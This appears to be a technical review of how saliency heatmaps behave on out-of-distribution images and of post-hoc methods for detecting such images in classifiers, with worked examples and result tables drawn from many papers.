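Even a classifier with carefully checked training data will receive images unlike any the data covered. If a digit classifier receives a picture of a shirt, it still labels the shirt as some digit, and an explanation method still produces a heatmap for that label. The heatmap often looks much like one from a classifier trained to recognize shirts, so it may not reveal that the image was out of distribution.

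### Why the map looks normal

Attribution methods such as gradients and Grad-CAM produce scores for any grid of pixel values, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Plotting software usually rescales these scores so that the highest gets the brightest colour. A map that peaks at 0.001 can then look the same as one that peaks at 10, which hides a difference that might have been a warning.

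Grad-CAM maps also look orderly because they are so coarse. In the system described in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), the map is an 8 by 8 grid of values that the software stretches to 299 by 299 pixels. Stretching so few values over so many pixels produces soft blobs for any image, and these look like findings on a brain scan.

Other heatmaps reproduce the outlines of the picture. With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero on any network, so if the picture is a shirt on a black background, only pixels in the shirt can have nonzero scores.

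Guided backpropagation and several related methods can also produce nearly the same heatmap for different classes, because they favour positive contributions and suppress negative ones as they work down from the output to the pixels. Suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to that neuron's neighbour. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the right. One layer down, the left and right shares are 67:33 for "cat" and 33:67 for "dog". After two layers they are 56:44 and 44:56, and after four layers 51:49 and 49:51. By then the two maps are almost the same and depend very little on what the top of the network computed.

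Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random values, one layer at a time from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one variant of LRP hardly changed when the upper layers were random. A network with a random top layer can't classify anything, so a map that barely changes doesn't explain a classification. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the LRP variants that work much like multiplying the gradient by the pixel value did better.

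### Clothing on the wrong classifier

The same paper tested directly what happens to a map when the image doesn't belong to the classifier's domain. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Adebayo and colleagues explained 190 of them on a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, then on classifiers trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. (ImageNet's categories include some clothing, so for that last classifier the pictures are unfamiliar mainly in style.)

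They compared the maps using two measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two pictures look and is 1 for identical pictures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank their pixels by score. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. Each cell below gives the SSIM and then the rank correlation between a map and the one from the Fashion-MNIST classifier.

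| Method | Digit classifier | Bird and dog classifier | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 / −0.01 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 0.12 / 0.07 |

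For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the maps from the wrong classifiers look fairly similar to the right one, but their pixel rankings are unrelated to its ranking. A person looking at the map notices the similarity but cannot see that the rankings disagree.

A tiny example shows how both can be true. Suppose that an object covers four pixels, which score 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 in one map and 0.90, 1.00, 0.85 and 0.95 in the other. From lowest to highest, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3. They differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. The rank correlation of $n$ pixels with rank differences $d_i$ is

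$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{4 \times 15} = 0.$$

On screen, the two maps are practically the same bright square.

The example leaves out the background. Adding twelve pixels that score zero in both maps raises the correlation to 0.97, because both maps then rank the object above the background. So a correlation near zero over a whole picture probably means that more has changed than the order of pixels within the garment. Integrated Gradients also gives negative scores to pixels that count against the label, and a sleeve that counts for the label on one classifier may count against it on another. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, has no negative scores, which may be why its rankings agreed somewhat on the two smaller classifiers.

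Guided backpropagation is the clearest exception to the near-zero correlations, as expected of a method that depends so little on the upper layers. PatternNet also reached a correlation of 0.32 on the ImageNet classifier. Some heatmaps were not visually similar either. On the ImageNet classifier, SSIM fell to 0.12 for Pattern Attribution and to 0.20 for the LRP variant that had failed the random-weights test. Adebayo and colleagues write that the similarity is particularly visible for ImageNet, but their own similarity scores are lowest there for 12 of the 15 methods. SSIM also gives high scores to pictures with large blank areas, because it counts two blank areas as a perfect match. It is fair to read scores of 0.57 to 0.70 as meaning that the heatmaps are similar enough not to alarm anyone, but not that they are indistinguishable.

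The network's internal activations contain evidence that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD), even though the heatmap doesn't show it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) computed an OOD score from these activations. The score ranked ImageNet pictures as more familiar than Fashion-MNIST pictures in 99.6% of pairs on one ImageNet classifier and 98.2% on another. *GAIA* (2023) found that even the gradients used by Grad-CAM contain far fewer exact zeros when the image is out-of-distribution. A program can count those zeros, but they aren't visible in the finished heatmap.

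### Fifty-four people and ten breeds of dog

In practice, people see the predicted label along with the heatmap, and the label alone might be enough to judge the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. For each classifier, participants saw pictures of four breeds with the predicted labels and heatmaps. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

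In the out-of-distribution condition, a sound classifier for ten dog breeds received images of other breeds. Participants declined to recommend it, citing the wrong labels rather than the maps. The choice among the three heatmap methods made no significant difference. Participants also rejected a classifier with a random top layer and one trained on random labels, again mainly because of the labels.

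The maps may still have contained a clue. Every label in the out-of-distribution condition was wrong by design, and anyone who knows dogs could see that, so participants didn't need the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that the result may not apply to tasks where people lack prior knowledge. That case is more worrying, because a reader who can't check the label can rely only on the map and the classifier's confidence.

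A third faulty classifier comes closer to that situation. The researchers trained it on images of dogs pasted onto a fixed background for each breed, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test images had the same backgrounds, so participants could learn little about the flaw from the labels and had to rely on the maps. For each type of map, most participants noted that it did not highlight the part they expected. Even so, some participants recommended the classifier, and the median ratings were 2 for gradients, 2 for SmoothGrad and 3 for Integrated Gradients. The average rating with Integrated Gradients was 3.05, slightly higher than the 2.81 for the sound classifier.

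### Plausible maps at a new hospital

Few people can tell at a glance whether a label on a chest X-ray is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH. They then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

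They measured plausibility by dividing the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. A uniform map scores 1. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had medians between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms. They then checked how well this measure ranks correct findings above false alarms, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the network's score and its threshold for reporting a finding ranked them better at all three sites, scoring 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

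In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half furthest from the threshold lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, choosing by plausibility gave a slightly higher false alarm rate than keeping every finding. Combining the two signals didn't help either. A rule fitted at the original hospital slightly penalized plausible maps, but in Hanoi it should have favored them.

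The Grad-CAM maps in this study passed the random-weights test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. This makes the result more informative than a failure by guided backpropagation would be. Share of the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist may notice subtler oddities within the lungs. But on Stanford X-rays with a radiologist benchmark, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the marked finding only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who pointed to the finding. On marked findings at the original hospital, the network's rate was 48.7%. Odd locations were therefore common even without a change of hospital, which makes them weaker evidence that an image is out of distribution.

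In networks of this design, the map is also mathematically tied to the class score, so it can't independently confirm the prediction. The DenseNet averages each learned pattern's grid over all positions, then takes a weighted sum of the averages. A class activation map is the weighted sum of the same grids, with the same weights, but without the averaging. The average of the map therefore equals the class score, apart from a constant. If an unfamiliar scanner inflates the score, the map shows how that inflated score is distributed over the image.

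### Tidier maps as a remedy

Some researchers treat strange-looking maps on unfamiliar images as a defect of the explanation method. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, studied methods that cut an image into regions and pick the most important ones, one at a time. They graded the results with two common scores. The insertion score is the average probability of the predicted class while a program reveals the regions in order of importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is the same average while the program removes them in that order, so lower is better.

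They report that both scores dropped by up to 40% on out-of-distribution images, and they propose a method that accounts for uncertainty. The results below are for a bird species classifier, using one of their ways of dividing the image.

| Images | Insertion, existing method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, existing method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds from the training collection's source | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
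| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Original birds with noise and distortion | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Objects that are not animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The existing method's insertion score fell by 28%, 49% and 57%, so 40% is too low a figure for the drop. But its deletion score also fell, by 6% to 38%, and a lower deletion score is better. If the maps had simply become worse, the deletion score should have risen.

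A drop in the classifier's confidence would explain why both scores fall, even if the maps are just as good. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 for a familiar bird, and the probability averages 80% of that value as the regions are revealed in order. The insertion score is 0.72. If the full image of an unfamiliar object only reaches a probability of 0.4, an equally good ordering scores 0.32. The deletion curve also starts lower and encloses less area. Dividing each score by the probability for the full image would roughly separate the effect of confidence from that of map quality.

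The new method estimates how stable the network is on each candidate region. It runs the network several times with random noise added to the weights, using more noise for inputs whose features lie far from the training average. On each run it records how sensitive the output is to the activations in each layer. It then measures how far these sensitivities lie from those of the training images, relative to their normal spread, and rescales the distance to a number $u$ between 0 and 1. The quality score adds $1-u$ to three existing terms, which reward regions that don't repeat each other, match the class and matter as a group. The method selects regions one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the total most.

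This raised insertion by 3% to 12% on the unfamiliar images in the table, although most of the gap to familiar birds remained. In a second experiment, on object detection, insertion rose in all eight comparisons, but deletion got worse in seven of them. On one set of unfamiliar images, the deletion score nearly quadrupled, from 0.028 to 0.105. These results are mixed for finding out what the network relied on, because the chosen regions were better at producing the answer by themselves, but removing them did less to weaken it.

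Gupta and colleagues also start from a doubtful premise, that a model which answers "cat" should highlight ears and whiskers even if the picture shows a dog. Such a map would be plausible, but if the classifier answered "cat" because of scattered patches of carpet, a faithful map would show those patches. In one of their examples, a bird classifier is shown a sweet pepper, and their method selects more compact regions than the existing one. No bird species is a correct answer for this image, but the compact map suggests that the classifier had a reason for its answer. The uncertainty term may make this worse, because it favours the regions on which the network behaves most as it did in training and so steers the map away from what is strange about the image. Reporting the value $u$ for the whole picture would be more useful to the reader than using it to make the map look better.

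Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, took the idea a step further by training the network to produce the desired map. They found that Grad-CAM maps drift as an image gets blurrier. In a photograph of a man and a fish, the map for "fish" moved to the man. So a heatmap can give a visible warning, at least for strong blur. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss,

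$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \omega\, L_{\text{map}},$$

where $L_{\text{map}}$ is the difference between the network's map for the blurred image and an ordinary network's map for the sharp original, and $\omega$ sets how much this difference counts.

Accuracy on blurred images improved, and people found the new maps more truthful and more helpful. The gain in accuracy suggests the network learned to make better use of what remains of the fish. But training can also lower $L_{\text{map}}$ by changing the gradients so that they outline the fish, whether or not the decision depends on it. Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map for the sharp image. In this report, a map is faithful if it represents what is important to the network's decision in the image it was given, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drifted map does this for the ordinary network. A hospital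 that adopted such training would get a more accurate classifier for blurred scans but lose the drifting map as a sign that a scan is too blurred to trust.

### Concept dictionaries under shift

A heatmap shows which part of an image the score came from, but not which features the network detected there. If the digit classifier's heatmap highlights a shirt, for example, we can't tell which strokes the shirt resembled. Concept dictionaries could supply this information. Researchers usually build them with a sparse autoencoder, which learns many directions in a network's activations, so that a few of them can approximately reconstruct the activations for any one image. Someone then names each direction by looking at the images that activate it most.

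Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, name the directions for two ImageNet classifiers. For the vision transformer, it also judged whether the most active concepts fitted the picture. They used 200 familiar images, 200 from other categories and 200 with altered appearance. The concepts fitted the familiar images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the difference was larger in later layers. A concept such as "white and brown dogs" on a picture without a dog is easier to recognize as a warning than a heatmap highlight in the wrong place.

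The dictionary still produces an explanation for every input, because this type of autoencoder keeps a fixed number of concepts active (between 128 and 384 of 2,048 for the vision transformer), whether or not any of them suits the image. A person or a second model must compare the concept names with the image to notice the warning, and a mismatch can also come from a badly chosen name.

The dictionary itself may also fit unfamiliar inputs badly. Suppose that on familiar images a network's activations lie along a single direction, and the dictionary contains only that direction. On unfamiliar images the activations lie at an angle of 60 degrees to it. The dictionary still reports its one concept at half strength, but it misses three quarters of the activation's squared length. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under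 Distribution Shift*, measure this misalignment as

$$\Delta = \left\| \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \right\|_F,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ projects activations onto the main directions that the network uses on the new inputs, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects them onto the main directions of the dictionary. The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1.22 out of a possible 1.41. They prove that the avoidable part of the loss grows with the square of $\Delta$.

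Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model, with questions designed to provoke false answers, by removing the 32 most important concepts and measuring how much the output changed. The effect rose from 0.74 with the old dictionary to 0.96 with the adapted one, on their scale. The rotation alone brought $\Delta$ to zero but lowered the effect to 0.44, so a perfect geometric fit didn't by itself make the explanation more faithful.

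The main experiments were on language models, so we don't yet know how much image classifiers would gain. The method also needs a batch of similar inputs, so it suits a hospital with a new scanner but not a single unusual image. A better-fitting dictionary can only describe the classifier's decision more accurately, without giving the classifier any more basis for making it.

### Reading order

A heatmap of an unfamiliar image is most likely to mislead if it is the first thing a person looks at. It is safer to check first whether the image resembles the training data, using an OOD score that doesn't depend on how the map looks. The brain tumour system, for example, rejects colour pictures, since MRI scans are grey, and then rejects any image for which at least one of three statistics from the classifier is abnormal. If an image fails the check, the software should withhold the map or show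 it with a clear warning, because a sensible-looking map can make a label seem justified when it may not be.

If an image passes, the reader should next check whether the correct label is among the classifier's classes and how far the score is from the threshold. After that, an odd heatmap is a good reason to investigate, as it was with the copyright tag, but an ordinary one is not evidence that the image is in-distribution.

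A quick check is to compute the map for a second label. If the maps for "7" and "2" show the same shirt, the shape comes from the picture and doesn't explain why the classifier chose 7. Comparing the scores before rescaling with typical values for familiar images also helps.

When a new kind of image keeps turning up, a few more examples can help show whether the classifier has learned that category. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gave ImageNet classifiers microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, and the labels scattered over many unrelated categories. Such scatter is a strong sign that the classifier hasn't learned the category, but consistent labels don't prove that it has, since a shared spurious cue can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

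A heatmap can also explain the OOD score instead of the label. *InFeR* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the OOD score, so the bright region is the part of the scene that most raises the score. The system is for visual navigation, but the same calculation works for any classifier whose OOD score has a gradient.

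## Measuring whether an image is out of distribution

An OOD score estimates how unusual an image is for a particular classifier. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the label or asks a person to review the image. Most of these scores are post-hoc, meaning developers can compute them from a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Three scores and a threshold

Two common scores use only the classifier's outputs, the logits $S_k$ and the softmax probabilities $P_k$. The first is one minus the highest probability. The second is the energy score:

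$$1 - \max_k P_k \qquad\qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, while logits of 102, 101 and 100 have an energy of −102.4. An image with the higher logits activates the network much more strongly, which usually means that it resembles the training images more.

A third score uses the features $z$, the list of activations just before the network's final layer:

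$$M = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

$\mu_c$ is the average feature list for training images of class $c$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, both individually and together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. When the features vary independently, it is the sum of the squared differences between the image's features and that class's averages, each divided by the feature's variance. Many papers reverse the signs of all three scores, so a high value means a familiar image.

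In an invented example, a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds has three features, which measure how much water, land and bird a picture shows. The average waterbird picture has the values (4, 0, 1), the average landbird picture has the values (0, 4, 1), and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The logit for "waterbird" is the water value and the logit for "landbird" is the land value, so the classifier ignores the bird.

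A duck on a pond has the values (3, 0, 1). Its logits are 3 and 0, which give a highest probability of 0.95 and an energy of $-\log(e^3 + e^0) = -3.05$. It differs from the average waterbird by 1 in one feature, so its squared distance is 1. A cat on a sofa has the values (0, 0, 0). Its highest probability is 0.5, its energy is −0.69, and its squared distance to either class is 16 + 1 = 17. The cat is the more unusual picture by all three scores.

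To set the threshold, a developer scores ordinary held-out images and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This method needs no OOD images, but it flags 5% of ordinary images as OOD by design. That rate holds only while ordinary images come from the same source as the held-out ones, so the threshold itself depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

Researchers report FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that the check accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Lower is better, and an uninformative score has an FPR95 of 95%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD and FPR95 is 40%. The check rejects 60 of the OOD images and 495 ordinary ones, so only about one in nine rejected images is OOD. A second measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more unusual score than a random ordinary image, and random scores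 give an AUROC of 50%.

### Unusual for whom?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an image comes from a different source. The highest probability measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog makes it unsure even if the training data contain many such pictures. The classifier may also confidently label an airplane "cat" if the image has the feature it uses to separate cats from dogs.

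Feature distances have a similar weakness, because a network learns only the features that help it distinguish its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

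They also estimated how much of the error a better formula could remove. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, using OOD examples that no real detector has. Even this classifier confused some of the images, so their features overlap. Irrelevant features caused most of the remaining error by adding noise. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped detect one kind of OOD image made detection of other kinds worse, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which kind to expect.

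They conclude from this that the whole approach is misconceived, but a practitioner doesn't need to go that far. A score that measures the wrong thing can still screen out most pictures of digits sent to an animal classifier. But their argument does imply that the scores will fail on images that share the features the classifier relies on.

### Lakes without ducks

A spurious cue is such a feature. In the invented classifier, a boat on a lake has the values (4, 0, 0). Its highest probability is 0.98 and its energy is −4.02, so by both scores the boat looks more familiar than the duck. Its squared distance is 1, the same as the duck's. The only evidence that the boat is out of distribution is the missing bird, and the bird feature has little weight in the distance and none in the logits.

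Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this with a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against water and land backgrounds. They call an image spurious OOD if it has the cue but no object from the known classes, and used photographs of land and water for this. Their non-spurious OOD images had neither, and came from two collections of scenes and one of house numbers. They also varied the training correlation $r$, the share of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land. These are the FPR95 values for the energy score:

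| Training correlation | OOD images with the cue | OOD images without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.3% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the check accepted about three quarters of the empty landscapes, twice the rate for images without the cue. This happened because the networks classified the landscapes by background, labeling 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

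The first row complicates the story. At a correlation of 0.5 the background says nothing about the bird, and the check still accepted 60% of the landscapes. The gap between the two columns is in fact widest there, at 41 points, and shrinks to 23 points at a correlation of 0.9. A stronger correlation made detection worse for both kinds of image, but much of the extra difficulty with landscapes probably comes from their backgrounds being common in the training data, whether or not they predict the label. (The results for landscapes also vary by 12 or 13 points between training runs, so the last two rows of that column are indistinguishable.)

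On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the networks classified hair as grey or not grey, and about 83% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. FPR95 was 71.28% for these images and 13.94% for images without faces, and the networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair".

Scores based on features solved only the easier case, images without the spurious cue. On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0.80% on these images, compared with 47.53% for the highest probability. On landscapes, which contain the cue, its FPR95 was still 69.35%. Testing only with house numbers and unrelated scenes would have made this detector look nearly perfect.

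### Newer detectors on images with the cue

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called SPROD for this case. SPROD averages the features of each class into a prototype and assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. Landbirds photographed over water tend to be assigned to the waterbird prototype, so SPROD gives these misclassified images their own prototype. It then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages. An image's OOD score is its distance to the nearest prototype. Landbirds over water are now close to a prototype, so a stricter threshold can still accept 95% of the birds.

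They compared it with 11 other post-hoc methods on images that carry the cue. The table gives FPR95 for three of the twelve.

| Benchmark | OOD images | Highest probability | Nearest training images | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landscapes | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA | Bald men | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | Backgrounds, some with a typical object | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
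| Animals MetaCoCo | Other animals in similar settings | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | Cues such as bird feeders, without the object | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Average | | 88.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

Even the method with the best average accepts half of these images. The refined prototypes don't explain the strong results on Waterbirds, because an older method that measures the distance to the nearest training images does just as well there. It matters more that both methods used features from a general pretrained network. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse. A network that was never trained to classify waterbirds has had no training pressure to discard the difference between a lake and a lake with a duck. This suggests running the OOD check on a separate, general network, although such networks have biases of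 their own, such as CLIP's sensitivity to text.

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, changes the training instead, and uses an explanation to do it. For each training image $x$, the method computes the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit, keeps only the pixels where it is largest, and makes an artificial outlier:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{top}}$$

With a large $\alpha$, this corrupts the selected pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. If the gradient highlights the bird, the outlier shows a corrupted bird over an intact lake. Training then rewards equal probabilities for all classes on these outliers, so the network learns not to predict a class confidently from the lake alone. FPR95 on landscapes was 11.37%, compared with 31.71% for the best of 29 competing methods, and on bald men it was 42.62%, compared with 50.38%. Accuracy on birds barely changed, from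 93.72% to 93.59%.

The method assumes that the gradient is largest on the object. If a network already relies on the water, the gradient may be largest there, and the outlier would then show an intact duck on ruined water. The good results on Waterbirds suggest that this didn't happen often there, but a developer should look at some of the outliers before trusting the method with a new dataset.

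These papers' results aren't comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name. On CelebA, the detector that uses the highest probability had an FPR95 of 56% in Regmi's tests, 84% in Ming and colleagues' tests and 99% in Zohrabi and colleagues' tests. The networks and training conditions matter as much as the choice of detector, so none of these percentages transfers to another classifier.

### Abnormal gradients

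Regmi uses an explanation to prepare training data. *GAIA* computes its out-of-distribution score from the gradients used to make an explanation, which are the gradients of the class score with respect to the grids of activations inside the network. It measures abnormality in two ways.

The zero-deflation measure is the share of positions in a grid where the gradient isn't exactly zero. Exact zeros are common in networks with ReLU functions, because a neuron whose output is zero passes no gradient back. OOD images produce far fewer of them, so their shares are higher. For grids $k$ with shares $\epsilon_k$, the OOD score is

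$$\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}.$$

Two grids with shares of 0.125 and 0.25 score 0.28, while shares of 0.75 and 0.5 score 0.90.

The channel-wise average measure uses the average gradient over each grid, which is the weight Grad-CAM gives that grid. These weights include more extreme values on OOD images. The measure considers all classes, not only the predicted one, and divides the size of each grid's average by the square root of the average gradient at the last layer, because the two quantities move in opposite directions when an image is OOD. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 56.72% with the grid averages alone, 67.02% with the last layer alone and 37.42% with both.

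On small images, zero-deflation with a ResNet-34 had a much lower average FPR95 than the best competing method: 3.26% versus 26.36% on CIFAR-10, and 29.10% versus 74.51% on CIFAR-100. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, however, it accepted 87.06% of TinyImageNet images as in-distribution. On full-size ImageNet pictures, the channel-wise measure did better than zero-deflation, but an older method that prunes activations had an even lower FPR95 of 32.18%.

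Both measures work less well on vision transformers, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of applying attribution methods to them. Many transformers also replace ReLU with smooth functions, which rarely give a gradient of exactly zero, leaving fewer zeros to count for the first measure. None of the published tests used images with a spurious cue and no object. A picture of a lake without a bird might well produce ordinary gradients if it activates the network the same way a waterbird picture does.

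### Showing the nearest training images

A count of zeros can't tell a person why the software rejected an image. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use a score that comes with examples. A counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that would give it a different label. Their method finds one for each class other than the predicted class, working with the features $z$ rather than the pixels, and averages the distances:

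$$\frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{y \neq \hat y} \frac{\lVert \mathrm{CF}(z, y) - z \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, $\hat y$ the predicted class, $\mathrm{CF}(z,y)$ the counterfactual for class $y$, and $\mu$ the average of all training features. For this score, a low value suggests that the image is OOD, since OOD images tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. With three classes, an image at a distance of 10 from the average scores 0.7 if its distances from its two counterfactuals are 6 and 8, and 0.25 if they are 2 and 3.

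Finding exact counterfactuals is slow, so the tests approximated them using training images. One version takes the nearest training image from each of the other classes, and the other starts from that image and looks for something closer. The better version had an FPR95 of 25.80% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than three existing methods, but 13.79% on CIFAR-100, where the best existing method had 50.45%. Stoica and colleagues suggest that having more classes makes the average more accurate. That can't be the whole reason, because ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet the gap there was much smaller, at 33.55% against 35.01% for the best existing method.

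The search returns two sets of training images to show the user. The nearest like neighbours are the closest images from the predicted class, and the nearest unlike neighbours are the closest from other classes. In one demonstration, a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The like neighbours were 3s that didn't look much like the 8, and the unlike neighbours showed that the 8 was closer to the 2s. None of the retrieved images matched the 8 well, as a person would expect for a class missing from the training data.

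They also gave the network an oddly written 5, which it classified as a 0. The like neighbours were 0s that did not resemble the input, but the closest unlike neighbours were 5s that did. The two unusual images call for different responses because a person can correct the label of the 5, but none of the six labels is correct for the 8.

These are two selected cases, and no user study has tested whether people make better decisions when they see the neighbours. The detector itself was mediocre on this task, with an FPR95 of 44.26%. The neighbours also come from the classifier's feature space, so for a boat on a lake they would probably be ducks on lakes. The small distance would suggest that the boat is in distribution, but a person looking at the pictures could notice that they have only the water in common, which the distance alone would not show.

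In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022) also use the nearest training image of the predicted class, but they train a second network to produce a heatmap of the difference between that image and the input. The heatmap's intensity is the OOD score. Training this network requires OOD images, so the score may depend on which ones are used.

### New classes and changed appearance

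Current detectors range from very good to nearly useless on images of new classes, depending on how similar the new classes are to the old ones. The detector from Karmacharya and colleagues compares an image's concept activations with the average for its predicted class at several layers, then averages the similarities. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it had the best average FPR95 of eight methods, at 26.4%. But its FPR95 was 3.5% on handwritten digits and 83.8% on SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble those in ImageNet.

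The network matters just as much. In the same comparison, the energy score accepted 11.9% of handwritten digits on a ResNet-50 and 99.0% on the vision transformer. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) found the same instability in methods that adjust the activations before computing a score. One of the best, SCALE, had an average FPR95 of 34.02% on a ResNet-50 and 89.52% on a vision transformer. SCALE multiplies the activations by a factor based on the ratio of their sum to the sum of the largest ones. With ReLU, no activation is negative, so this ratio is always at least 1. Many newer networks allow negative activations, which can make the sum of all activations small or negative, and the factor is then no longer meaningful.

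Their own method sorts an image's activations and replaces the largest with the average largest value from ordinary images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It was worse than SCALE on the ResNet-50, at 40.92%, but reached 55.19% on the transformer. A detector's published ranking is therefore a poor guide unless the developer uses the same network.

Detectors do worst when the classes stay the same and the appearance changes slightly. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set collected to match the original ImageNet, and GenImage contains AI-generated pictures. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested post-hoc methods on both, and most had an AUROC between 54% and 59%, hardly better than guessing. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that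 generated images were among the hardest to detect, along with adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors.

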